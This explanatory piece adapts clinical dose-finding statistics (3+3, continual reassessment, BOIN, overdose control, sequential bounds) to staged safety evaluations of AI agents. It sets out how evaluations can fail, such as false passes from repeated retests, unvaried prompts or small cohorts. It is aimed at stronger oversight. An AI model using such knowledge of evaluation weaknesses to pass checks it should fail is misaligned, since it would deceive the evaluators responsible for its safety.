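The last row is the most recent count and the first to show a real shift. The 3+3 rule's closest rival, used in 32% of the protocols, was the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which compares the observed toxicity rate with a stated target. OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*, a summary by one of the study's authors, says that the count covered 367 trials and that the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75% over the period.

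The change may be smaller across cancer research as a whole. The study grew out of work at a single research network, the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, according to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025). *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* found fixed rules in 42 of 58 cancer protocols (72%). Timing explains part of the difference, because trials published in 2020 to 2022 had usually chosen their designs years earlier. Company funding is a less likely explanation, since Li and colleagues found no significant difference in design between company-run and university-run trials.

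The 3+3 rule stayed in use even though many alternatives existed. Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers proposing new dose-finding methods since 1990, fewer than a tenth of them based on fixed rules. They suggest that doctors and safety boards did not know the new methods, that many papers came without usable software, and that researchers had tested most designs only in simulations. Use of BOIN, one of the newer designs, increased after the FDA formally accepted it as fit for purpose in 2021, though easy-to-use software may have mattered as much. In January 2026 the agency went further and issued draft guidance that describes several of the newer designs (Mukherjee, 2026, *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*).

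### Clearing an AI model after a few clean runs

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent three attempts to break into a practice network and, when all three fail, gives it another tool. This is the first step of the 3+3 rule, so by the same bound, the agent's true success rate could be as high as 63%.

AI evaluators will often need to detect much lower rates than oncologists do. In the previous section's worked example, the tolerable rate of precursor events was 1 in 2,000 interactions. A model that produced them in 1 interaction in 20, 100 times the tolerable rate, would pass a level of the 3+3 rule 97% of the time.

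The comparison with oncology fails because tests on a model are often much easier to repeat. An oncologist stops at three or six patients because each may receive a useless or harmful dose, and because each cohort takes weeks. An evaluator can often run the same model hundreds of times in a day, and three hundred clean runs would lower the bound to about 1%. The evaluator also has no reason to hurry through low exposure levels, since no patient is being deprived of treatment, and can return to any level with an identical copy of the model. A sample of three is therefore unjustified for most automated tests. It is easier to defend when each result needs weeks of work by human participants, or when one containment failure could do real damage.

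Extra runs help only if they vary in the ways an attacker's attempts would. Three hundred runs of one prompt measure only the model's response to that prompt, and an attacker will try others. Patients in a clinical trial differ naturally, but an evaluator has to build variety into the test.

Cheap runs also make it easy to repeat a failed test until the model passes. A model that produces a harm event in 50% of runs has a 17% chance of passing a level of the 3+3 rule in one try, but a 61% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. A developer who adjusts the model after each failure has a legitimate reason to retest it, but if the adjustments have no effect, the chance of a false pass over five tries is still 61%. The evaluator therefore has to limit the number of retests in advance and count the failures along with the pass.

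## Rules that learn from all the data

Statisticians have proposed alternatives to the 3+3 rule that aim at a stated target rate and use more of the results. The oldest is the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) describes its aim as giving each patient the dose that the investigators would have recommended if the trial had ended just before that patient joined.

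### The continual reassessment method

Before the trial, the investigators guess the rate of dose-limiting toxicity at every level. A single number, the exponent a, then adjusts all the guesses together:

estimated rate at level i = (guess for level i)ᵃ

If a is 1, the guesses stand. Because every guess lies between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent raises all the estimates and a larger one lowers them. After each cohort, the investigators take these steps:

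1. Find the exponent that best fits the results from all levels so far.
2. Use it to re-estimate the rate at every level, including levels that nobody has received.
3. Give the next cohort the level whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

When the planned number of patients runs out, they recommend the level that the next patient would have received.

A curve with one adjustable number cannot match the true rates at every level, but it only has to be roughly right near the target, where most patients end up. O'Quigley and Conaway report that in the 1990 simulations, this curve beat a more flexible one with two adjustable numbers in trials of up to about 25 patients, even when the flexible curve had generated the data.

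#### One update worked by hand

Suppose that the guesses for five levels are 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%, and the target is 25%. The first three subjects receive level 2, and one of them has a harm event. Apart from a constant, the probability of that result is:

L(a) = 0.12ᵃ × (1 − 0.12ᵃ)²

This is highest when 0.12ᵃ equals the observed rate of one in three, which gives a = ln(1/3) ÷ ln(0.12) ≈ 0.518. The next cohort goes down to level 1, whose estimated rate is now closest to the target.

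| Level | Guess | Estimate after 1 event in 3 at level 2 | Estimate after 0 in 3 more at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 49% | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 64% |

The 3+3 rule would have treated three more subjects at level 2. If none of the three subjects at level 1 has an event, the best exponent rises to about 0.754, and the next cohort returns to level 2. If one has an event, the next cohort stays at level 1. If two do, the estimate for level 1 rises to 45%, and a separate stopping rule has to end the trial because there is no lower level.

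The first decision depended on the guess for level 1, which nobody had received. If that guess had been 2% instead of 5%, the new estimate for level 1 would have been 13%, and the next cohort would have stayed at level 2. The spacing of the guesses matters more than their general optimism or pessimism. Squaring all five guesses would change no decision here, because the fitted exponent would halve to compensate.

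A trial can still find the right dose level when the initial guesses about toxicity are wrong. O'Quigley and Conaway give an invented example with six levels and a target toxicity rate of 20%. The guessed rates for levels 2 and 3 were 7% and 20%, but the true rates were 22% and 45%. None of the first six patients, treated at levels 1 and 2, had a toxicity, but two of the three at level 3 did. The remaining seven patients all received level 2, the correct level. Its estimated toxicity rate at the end of the trial was 21%, with a 90% confidence interval from 7% to 39%, so the trial did not measure the risk very precisely.

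#### Before the first harm event

The calculation fails until at least one subject has had an event and at least one has not. With no events, the best fit is a rate of zero at every level.

One solution is to use a simple rule until the first event and then switch to a model. Burnett and colleagues describe a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin that gave each new level to a single patient as long as side effects stayed mild. The 11th patient, at 4,000 ng/kg, had the first dose-limiting toxicity, and the investigators then used the model to choose doses. After 37 patients, they recommended 5,600 ng/kg, where the estimated rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 16%, because the target was 20% and the estimate for the next level was 31%. Under the 3+3 rule, the ten levels before the first toxicity would have taken at least 30 patients. During the trial, the investigators also reclassified that toxicity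 as not dose-limiting. They could refit the curve and continue, whereas the 3+3 rule has no procedure for a changed result.

The other solution is Bayesian: the investigators start with a prior, a probability distribution for the exponent before any results, and update it after each cohort. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested an exponential prior, whose density falls as e⁻ᵃ. The table shows this prior applied to the same five guesses after three subjects at level 1 have had no events.

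| Level | Average estimated rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 23% | 39% |
| 4 | 34% | 62% |
| 5 | 47% | 83% |

Level 3 is closest to the target, so the method would skip level 2 based on three subjects at the lowest level. A shortcut from the 1990 paper, which averages the exponent instead of the rates, would go straight to level 4.

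### Capping the risk of an overdose

In 1998 Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control. Trial investigators calculate the probability that each dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose and give the next patient the highest dose for which that probability stays below a cap, often 25%. In the example above, a cap of 25% allows level 2 and rules out level 3.

Burnett and colleagues describe a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used a version of this rule. Each new patient received the largest dose whose toxicity rate had less than a 25% probability of exceeding 33%. Two of the 19 patients had dose-limiting toxicities. The investigators chose 750 mg, which had a 7.3% probability of excessive toxicity by the end of the trial.

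The cap limits only the risk that the model estimates. Burnett and colleagues note that the rule can even recommend a higher dose just after a patient has had a dose-limiting toxicity. Caution may also mean that more patients receive doses too weak to help them. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018) report in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule* that the original rule underestimates the tolerated dose in many realistic scenarios. Some trials therefore start with a strict cap and relax it as results accumulate.

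Mozgunov and Jaki keep the continual reassessment method but change how it measures distance from the target. With a target of 30%, the ordinary method treats estimates of 20% and 40% as equally good. Their version chooses the level with the smallest penalty:

penalty = (p − target)² ÷ (pᶜ(1 − p)²⁻ᶜ)

Setting c to 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.024 at 20% and 0.031 at 40%, so the lower level is chosen. In a replay of a breast cancer trial of everolimus in which all three regimens had proved very toxic, the ordinary method took 21 patients and 10 toxicities to reach the point where a doctor would stop the trial, and the modified one took 9 patients and 4 toxicities. The first cohort's results were picked by hand and the rest shuffled, so the replay is only an illustration. In simulations, the modified method found the right dose as often on average as the ordinary one, with fewer toxicities.

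### Interval designs

An interval design replaces the curve with two fixed boundaries. The next cohort gets a higher dose if the observed toxicity rate at the current dose is at or below the lower boundary, a lower dose if the rate is above the upper boundary, and the same dose otherwise.

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) derives its boundaries from three rates: the target, φ; a rate low enough to mean that the dose is too weak, φ₁; and a rate high enough to mean that it is too toxic, φ₂. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the recommended defaults as φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ, which are 18% and 42% for a target of 30%.

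The lower boundary is the observed rate at which the data fit φ₁ and φ equally well. With y events in n subjects, that happens when:

φʸ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ʸ = φ₁ʸ(1 − φ₁)ⁿ⁻ʸ

Taking logarithms and dividing by n leaves only the observed rate, y/n, so the same boundary works for any number of subjects:

lower boundary = ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

For the 30% target, this is ln(0.82/0.70) ÷ ln(0.246/0.126) = 0.158 ÷ 0.669 ≈ 0.236. The same argument with φ and φ₂ gives the upper boundary:

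upper boundary = ln[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ₂)] ÷ ln[φ₂(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ₂))]

This is ln(0.70/0.58) ÷ ln(0.294/0.174) = 0.188 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 0.359. If the three rates are equally plausible at the start, these boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision.

| Events in six subjects | Observed rate | Interval design | 3+3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Go up | Go up |
| 2 | 33% | Stay | Stop and return to the level below |
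| 3 | 50% | Go down | Stop and return to the level below |

For a first cohort of three, the two rules agree on whether to go up, stay or go down. They differ later because the interval design can return to a level it has left. Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, give an invented trial in which two of the first three patients at level 4 have a toxicity. The 3+3 rule would stop and recommend level 3. The interval design goes down, sees no toxicities in three more patients at level 3, and tries level 4 again. By the end, five of 17 patients at level 4 (29%) have had a toxicity, which is almost exactly the target rate.

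Another rule permanently removes a level, and all those above it, when the probability that its event rate is above the target exceeds 95%. With a uniform prior and a target of 30%, that probability is 87% after three events in six subjects and 97% after four, so the trial could return to the level after three events but not after four.

During the trial, BOIN uses only the results from the current level, including those from earlier visits to that level. At the end, it pools results across levels using isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring rates that are out of order. If two of six patients had a toxicity at level 2 and one of six at level 3, both levels get an estimate of three in 12, or 25%.

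Some other interval designs are less safe. The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI) scores each interval by dividing the probability that the toxicity rate lies in it by the interval's width. Yuan and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a target rate of 20%. Suppose the results give a 90% probability that the current dose is too toxic and a 9% probability that it is about right. The "about right" interval is only 6 percentage points wide, so it scores 0.09 ÷ 0.06 = 1.5, while the "too toxic" interval scores 0.90 ÷ 0.77 = 1.17. Because the "about right" score is higher, the next patient gets the same dose, despite strong evidence that it is too toxic.

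### Levels that cannot be fully ranked

All these rules need the levels to be ordered by risk. In 2011, Wages and colleagues adapted the continual reassessment method for drug combinations whose order is only partly known. The investigators list the plausible complete orderings and fit the curve under each one. They then choose the ordering best supported by the results and the prior weights, and use it to pick the next combination.

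Suppose an evaluator can give an agent more tools, more time or both. The unchanged agent is the least risky and the agent with both additions is the most risky, but either addition alone could be the riskier of the two. The guessed harm rates, from the least risky configuration to the most, are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, and the target is 25%. The agent causes harm events in two of six runs with more tools and in none of six runs with more time. Those results are about seven times as likely if more tools are riskier than more time as they are if the reverse is true. If the evaluator gave the two orderings equal weight at first, the probability that more tools are riskier is now 88%.

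Under that ordering, the estimates are 9% for more time, 21% for more tools and 41% for both, so the next runs use more tools. Under the other ordering, they are 27% for more time and 13% for more tools, so the next runs would use more time.

The number of possible orderings grows quickly with the size of the grid. A three-by-three grid has 42, according to Chen and Mozgunov (2024), in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*, and a four-by-four grid has 24,024. Investigators usually list only a few. In simulated trials with 60 patients on the smaller grid, Chen and Mozgunov found that a commonly recommended set of six orderings led to the right combination about 30% of the time on average, close to a theoretical benchmark of 31%. But when the right combination was in the middle of the grid, the success rate was 15%, against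 a benchmark of 26%. A better-chosen set of six raised that rate to 26%, though it did worse in some other scenarios. Adding patients would not necessarily have fixed the first set, because a design can settle permanently on the wrong combination.

### How the rules compare in simulations

Statisticians compare designs by inventing true toxicity rates, simulating thousands of trials and counting how often each design picks the right dose. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper about the kidney disease FSGS, compares the continual reassessment method with the 3+3 rule in 10,000 simulated trials for each of four sets of true rates. The right dose is one with a 30% toxicity rate.

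| True rates at levels 1 to 4 | Rule | Chose too low a level | Chose a right level | Chose too high a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 3+3 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| | Continual reassessment | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| 5%, 5%, 30%, 30% | 3+3 | 54% | 46% | none higher |
| | Continual reassessment | 28% | 72% | none higher |
| 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% | 3+3 | 70% | 31% | none higher |
| | Continual reassessment | 58% | 42% | none higher |
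| 0%, 25%, 30%, 45% | 3+3 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| | Continual reassessment | 54% | 34% | 12% |

Continual reassessment picks a right level more often than the 3+3 rule in every comparison, with only about 12 patients per trial. Most of its advantage comes from underdosing less often. But where a more toxic level exists, it also picks that level about twice as often or more.

Yuan and colleagues compared BOIN with the 3+3 rule across 16 sets of true rates for each of four targets, with 30 patients per trial. When the 3+3 rule stopped early, they gave the remaining patients the dose it had chosen. For a target of 25%, BOIN picked the right dose more often, usually by 12 to 16 percentage points. When the right dose was the highest available, BOIN picked it almost three times as often as the 3+3 rule did.

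The same study measured the risk of treating more than 60% of a trial's patients above the tolerated dose. This is more informative than an average over thousands of trials, because investigators run a trial only once. With targets of 25% and 30%, the 3+3 rule generally had the lowest risk. The mTPI design's risk often exceeded 40% with a target of 25%. This safety result is more credible because it favours the 3+3 rule over BOIN, which Yuan helped to invent.

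*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* is more favourable to the newer designs, citing simulations in which they treat fewer patients at doses that are too toxic or too weak. That claim combines two errors that matter differently. A trial can reduce the total by treating far fewer patients at weak doses, even if it treats a few more at toxic ones.

A good simple rule can do as well as the newer designs when the true rates at neighbouring levels are far apart. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* tested three neighbouring levels with true rates of 4%, 20% and 71%, and a target of 20%. Continual reassessment chose the right level about 76% of the time, as did a simple rule that adds at most two further cohorts of three. A rule with cohorts of four chose the right level about 79% of the time.

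In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three levels and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule was right 46% of the time on average, while continual reassessment was right 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the prior and the cohort size. In the worst single scenario, continual reassessment was right only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the 3+3 rule.

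Strict overdose control can also keep a trial from finding any dose. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compared seven designs in 15 scenarios. A two-parameter model with a 25% overdose cap had a low success rate, especially when the lowest dose was the right one, probably because the cap tended to stop the trial early.

### Objections and repairs

#### Recommendations that nobody can check

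Doctors often see the continual reassessment method as a black box because they cannot work out its recommendations from the results. *Dose transition pathways* (Yap, Billingham and colleagues, 2015) proposes tabulating in advance the decision for every possible set of upcoming results. In the worked example, after one of three subjects at level 2 has an event, the table would show a return to level 2 if no subject at level 1 has an event, and a stay at level 1 if one does.

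*Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* reports that investigators in a trial weighing benefit against toxicity often used such tables in their dose-selection meetings. They especially wanted to know which results would change the dose or stop the trial. The tables also exposed seemingly counter-intuitive recommendations before any patient was affected. An interval design needs only one short table for the whole trial.

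#### Early jumps

The cancer trial described earlier, which jumped from the third to the sixth level and harmed half its patients, shows how the guesses can cause a jump. Oron and Hoff give the guesses as 7%, 16%, 30%, 40%, 46% and 53%, with a target of 30%. Because the guesses rise slowly at the upper levels, results that lower the estimate at level 3 from 30% to 10% also lower the estimate at level 6 to the 30% target. Oron and Hoff also recalculated the final estimates and found that level 2, which no patient had received, was closer to the target at 28% than the recommended level 3 at 43%.

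Another trial had 15 dose levels. After 16 patients had no toxicities, the investigators agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. Both patients at level 7 then had dose-limiting toxicities, but the model's recommended next level was 9. The investigators paused the trial, adopted a two-parameter curve and heavier penalties for toxicity, and continued at level 6, where two of nine patients had a toxicity.

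The usual ban on skipping levels would have prevented both jumps. Investigators can also forbid any increase straight after a toxicity. Another trial, from the same cancer centre and year as the one that jumped to level 6, followed the no-skipping rule. It settled on its third level, where seven of 23 patients had a toxicity, or about 30%, which was the target.

#### Dependence on the guesses

Before the trial, investigators can test the guesses by simulation and change them if some plausible set of true rates leads to bad decisions. Lee and Cheung developed a systematic way to choose the guesses, and Yin and Yuan proposed averaging over several sets of guesses.

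*Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) applied six different sets to data from a trial of the cancer drug AZD3514. All six led to the same tolerated dose as the 3+3 rule, with fewer patients treated at doses that were too weak or too toxic. This is reassuring, but it covers only one drug, and Hinsley's simulations show that the prior can matter a great deal in a small trial.

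#### Settling too soon

Because each cohort receives the dose currently estimated to be best, the first few results can keep a trial at one level. Oron and Hoff simulated trials of 32 patients and found that continual reassessment and an interval design found the right dose about as often as up-and-down rules, which use only recent results. But the number of cohorts treated at the right dose varied much more between trials than under up-and-down rules. Reordering the same simulated patients often changed the outcome substantially. Oron and Hoff warn that settling on a dose does not prove it is right.

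### What an AI evaluator would have to supply

All of these rules require a defined harm event, a target rate, and results before the next decision, though some extensions allow for harm that appears late. The other inputs vary by rule.

| Rule | Further inputs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment | Ordered levels, a guess for each level, and either a prior or a rule to use until the first event | The guesses determine the forecast for untested levels |
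| Overdose control | Ordered levels, a model with a prior, and a cap such as 25% | A confident but wrong model makes the cap useless |
| BOIN | Ordered levels, rates that count as too low and too high, cohort size, maximum number of runs, and a cut-off for removing a level | A small clean cohort always permits a higher level |
| Partial-order reassessment | Guesses for each place in the order, a list of plausible orderings, and a weight for each | The list may leave out the right ordering |

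The guesses are the hardest input to defend. A drug developer can base them on animal studies and similar drugs. An AI evaluator might have only results from earlier models, and guesses based on those can be too low for a newer model. In the earlier example, where the jump was from 3% at level 4 to 45% at level 5, the prediction for level 5 using the worked example's guesses would have been only 10%.

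Running many tests at a low level can make this problem worse. Suppose an evaluator runs level 1 a hundred thousand times and sees 100 harm events, a rate of 0.1%. The fitted exponent is then about 2.31, and the estimate for level 5 is 25%, exactly on target, although nobody has tested levels 2 to 5. A 25% overdose cap would rule out level 5 but still allow level 4. So much data leaves almost no uncertainty about the exponent within the model, but it provides no evidence that the curve has the right shape. More runs at level 1 would not fix this, so the evaluator has to rely on the no-skipping rule for protection.

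BOIN avoids the guesses, but its usual cohort sizes are far too small for rare events. If the tolerable precursor rate is 1 in 2,000, the default boundaries are to go up a level when the observed rate is at most about 1 in 2,550 and down when it is at least about 1 in 1,680. The rule therefore permits a higher level after 100 runs with no events, a result that a model with ten times the tolerable rate would produce 61% of the time. With 10,000 runs per cohort, the evaluator would go up after three or fewer events, stay after four or five, and go down after six or more. A model with twice the tolerable rate would then go up only about 1% of the time.

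When an evaluator can do thousands of varied runs at every level, estimating each level's rate directly is simpler and safer than fitting a curve that shares information across levels. The model-based rules are more useful when each result is expensive, as in an uplift study with human participants. Zhou, Liu and colleagues maintain a free calculator, *Bayesian Optimal Interval (BOIN) Design for Phase I Clinical Trials*, which simulates trials from whatever true rates the user enters. An evaluator should include at least one set of rates with a sudden jump at the top level.

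## What the statistical guarantees promise

Some claims about escalation designs are theorems that hold for any true harm rates, while others are theorems that hold only if those rates follow an assumed curve. Claims about how often a design picks the right dose usually come from simulations, so they apply only to true rates like the simulated ones.

### Coherence

A design is coherent if it never raises the dose straight after a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, and never lowers it straight after a patient has none. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) extends the definition to cohorts. The next cohort must not get a higher dose if the share of patients with dose-limiting toxicities in the last one was at or above the target rate, or a lower dose if the share was at or below it.

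The basic Bayesian version of the continual reassessment method has been proven coherent. A single exponent sets the estimated risk of harm at every level, so a harm event raises all the estimates, and the level whose estimate is closest to the target can only stay the same or fall. Where no proof exists, Cheung suggests checking every possible sequence of outcomes by computer or adding a rule that forbids incoherent moves.

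*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) proves that overdose control is coherent as long as its cap stays fixed. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) proves that raising the cap after a toxicity can make it incoherent. In one simulated trial with a 25% cap, a toxicity in the second patient would have led to a higher dose only if the investigators had then raised the cap to 50%. By the 24th patient, raising it to 30% would have been enough, because each new result changed the estimates less. Real trials have raised the cap by four or five percentage points at a time. Wheeler proposes raising it only after patients without a toxicity.

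Coherence restricts the direction of a step but not its size. The jump from the third level to the sixth in the cancer trial described earlier was coherent because no patient had experienced a toxicity before it.

### Consistency

A design is consistent if, with probability 1, it eventually gives every new subject the right level. The definition doesn't limit how long this takes, so a consistent design can still be wrong most of the time in a trial of 30 patients. Long-run behaviour matters more in AI evaluations than in clinical trials, because an evaluator may do thousands of runs.

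Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that the continual reassessment method is consistent if the investigators' guesses are close enough to the truth. O'Quigley and Conaway give the exact condition, which is that the curve must identify the right level whenever its exponent is chosen to match the true rate at any one level.

A jump can break this condition. In the earlier example, the guesses were 5%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 55%, the true rates were 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 45%, and the target was 25%. After many runs at level 4, the curve matches the 3% rate there and predicts 10% at level 5. Because 10% is closer to the target than 3%, the evaluator moves up. After many runs at level 5, the curve matches the 45% rate there and predicts 29% at level 4. Because 29% is closer to the target than 45%, the evaluator moves down again, and the design never settles on one level. In the long run, about 59% of runs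 are at level 5 and about 28% of all runs end in harm. This overall rate is close to the target even though no single level has a true rate near 25%.

Cheung describes a weaker guarantee, that the design eventually stays at levels whose true rates fall within a range around the target, though not necessarily at the best level. This range is called the indifference interval and could be, for example, 20% plus or minus six points. Statisticians can narrow it by adjusting the guesses, but Cheung warns that a narrow interval doesn't ensure good results in a small trial.

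Overdose control has a consistency theorem too, with stronger conditions. Tighiouart and Rogatko's version requires a dose known to cause no toxicity, another with a known, very high toxicity rate, and a curve between them whose steepness is the only unknown. They report that in more than ten years of designing such trials, no clinical researcher they worked with chose a model with a single unknown, so the theorem does not cover those trials.

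The problem remains without an assumed curve. Cheung gives an example with cohorts of two and a target of 20%, in which the investigators estimate each level's rate from the data alone, requiring only that rates never fall as the dose rises. Neither patient at level 1 has a toxicity, but one of two at level 2 does. The estimate for level 2 is then 50%, so the trial returns to level 1. Results from level 1 can never lower the estimate for level 2, so the trial stays at level 1 even after a long series of patients without a toxicity. If level 2 is really the right dose, with a 20% rate, the chance of getting stuck this way is at least 36%, the chance of at least one toxicity in two patients (1 − 0.8²).

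### Why treating everyone at the best estimate can prevent learning

The same conflict affects every design that gives each subject the dose that currently looks best. *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2010) proves that no design is guaranteed to settle permanently on the right level for every possible set of harm rates that increase with dose. So investigators who always use their current best estimate can't be sure of learning the right level, even with unlimited patients, unless they make strong assumptions about how harm rises with dose.

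The proof compares two possible worlds that differ at one level. Suppose the target is 30% and level 2 has a rate of 27% in both worlds. Level 3 has a rate of 45% in world A, where level 2 is the correct choice, and 30% in world B, where level 3 is.

1. Suppose that some design always settles on the right level. In world A it must eventually stay at level 2. There is therefore some finite series of results after which it has a chance of never leaving level 2.
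2. The same series of results could occur in world B, because every rate is above 0% and below 100%.
3. From then on, the design observes only level 2, where the two worlds are identical. It therefore has the same chance of staying there forever in world B, where level 2 is wrong.

This contradicts the assumption that the design always settles on the right level. The proof doesn't show how likely a design is to settle on the wrong one, and for some designs and rates the chance could be tiny.

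Investigators can avoid the problem by continuing to test the levels on both sides of the target. Azriel and colleagues adapt a 1981 design by Mukerjee that treats patients in pairs, one at the level estimated to be just below the target and one at the level just above. They prove that this design finds the right level in the long run as long as the rates increase with the level. They also propose a randomised design that uses the less promising of the two levels with probability 1/k at the kth decision between them. The expected number of such tests is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit but very slowly, reaching about 7 after 1,000 decisions and 14 after a million. Investigators therefore keep learning about both levels, while the chance that each new patient gets the right level approaches 100%.

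In small trials this theoretical advantage hardly shows. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated trials of 50 patients each, with true rates of 7%, 11%, 23%, 43%, 84% and 98% at the six levels. The third level is the correct choice for both targets. The randomised design is a version that explores more at the start.

| Target | Result | Continual reassessment | Both neighbours equally | Randomised |
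|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Trials that found the right level | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| | Patients treated at the right level | 44% | 38% | 41% |
| 30% | Trials that found the right level | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| | Patients treated at the right level | 51% | 37% | 42% |

Continual reassessment did worse in a second scenario with flatter rates, but this comparison is unreliable because the levels the paper labels as right in that scenario don't match its own definition.

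Doctors have an ethical reason to accept the risk of settling on the wrong dose. O'Quigley and Conaway argue that the rules for human trials forbid giving a patient a worse dose to benefit future patients, but say that this might be allowed in animal experiments, or in trials with healthy volunteers where severe side effects are very unlikely. Bartroff and Lai instead balance the interests of current and future patients by choosing doses that minimise the expected total loss from giving patients wrong doses and from making a wrong final recommendation. The result is a weighted mixture of the best dose for the current patient and the most informative dose. They report good results in simulations, but Cheung points out that the true rates in all these simulations followed the assumed curve.

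An AI evaluator has no duty to treat a copy of a model, so they can choose the more informative level. But certainty requires repeated tests just above the target. If the next level up could cause serious harm outside the test environment, the evaluator has to give up that certainty.

### What an overdose bound limits

Overdose control caps the Bayesian probability that a dose is too high. This probability matches the actual frequency of overdoses only on average, over many drugs whose true dose-toxicity curves vary as the prior assumes. For a single drug, every dose after the first could be too high even under this cap.

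The 25% cap applies separately to each patient, so even when the model is right, up to about seven patients in a trial of 30 could be expected to receive too high a dose. The cap also doesn't limit how far a dose can exceed the tolerated one. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that a 25% cap amounts to treating an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size.

Their trial of the cancer drug naptumomab estafenatox illustrates how omitting a factor can lead to the wrong doses. The target rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 20%, and the investigators adjusted each dose for the patient's level of antibodies against the drug, but not for the type of cancer. The overall rate was below the target, at six of 39 patients (15%), but it was much higher among patients with kidney cancer (four of 11, or 36%) than among the others (two of 28, or 7%). Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that the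 patients with kidney cancer received too much of the drug and the others too little. This evidence is only suggestive, because four events in 11 patients are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 69%. An AI evaluator who pools novices with experts could make the same mistake.

### How many clean runs a rare event needs

Bounding a harm rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no harmful events, by the rule of three (an upper bound of about 3/n after n such runs). If one event occurs, the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in total for the same bound, and if two occur, about 63,000. At $10 a run, 30,000 runs cost $300,000.

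A model that is safe enough can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 clean runs is only 22%. For an 80% chance of passing with no events, the true rate must be about 1 in 134,000, roughly a thirteenth of the limit. Evaluators should therefore plan for more runs than the minimum and decide beforehand how many events they will allow.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always causes harm or never does. The 30,000 runs then provide only as much information as 300, so the bound is 1%. Attackers who adapt to the model also break the assumption.

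Testing several levels also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong, to as much as 30% for six separate 95% bounds. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the evaluator can allow each level a sixth of the 5%. For the earlier limit of 1 in 2,000, this raises the number of clean runs needed per level from about 6,000 to about 9,600.

### Repeated looks at the data

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who sees one event may be tempted to add runs until the bound falls below the limit. Each time the evaluator rechecks the bound, an unsafe model gets another chance to pass by luck.

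Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, at which the model should fail. The evaluator first looks after 6,000 runs and passes the model if there were no events. Otherwise the evaluator looks again after 9,500 runs and allows up to one event, then after 12,600 and allows up to two, and so on. Each look on its own has a 5% chance of a false pass. Over five looks the chance is 12%, and with no limit on the number of looks a false pass eventually becomes certain.

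A time-uniform bound removes this problem because it has a 95% chance of being right at every moment at once. One way to get such a guarantee is to keep a running score. The evaluator picks a rate well below the limit, such as 1 in 20,000, and starts with a score of 1. Each result then multiplies the score by its probability at the lower rate divided by its probability at the limit:

clean run: (1 − 1/20,000) ÷ (1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 1.00045

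harm event: (1/20,000) ÷ (1/2,000) = 0.1

If the true rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every run and pass the level as soon as the score reaches 20.

| Harm events so far | Runs needed with one planned look | Runs needed when looking at any time |
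|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 6,700 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 11,800 |
| 2 | 12,600 | 16,900 |

Being able to check the results at any time requires about 700 extra runs if no event occurs, and more after each event. This seems worthwhile for automated tests, where evaluators watch the results arrive. The method also works if each run depends on earlier ones, provided that an unsafe model's chance of harm never falls below the limit during the test.

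### How SafeOpt certifies the next point

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of an unknown system in few tests, using a statistical model of past results to choose each new test. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the requirement that every tested setting be safe. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers, and medical researchers have used them for deep brain stimulation.

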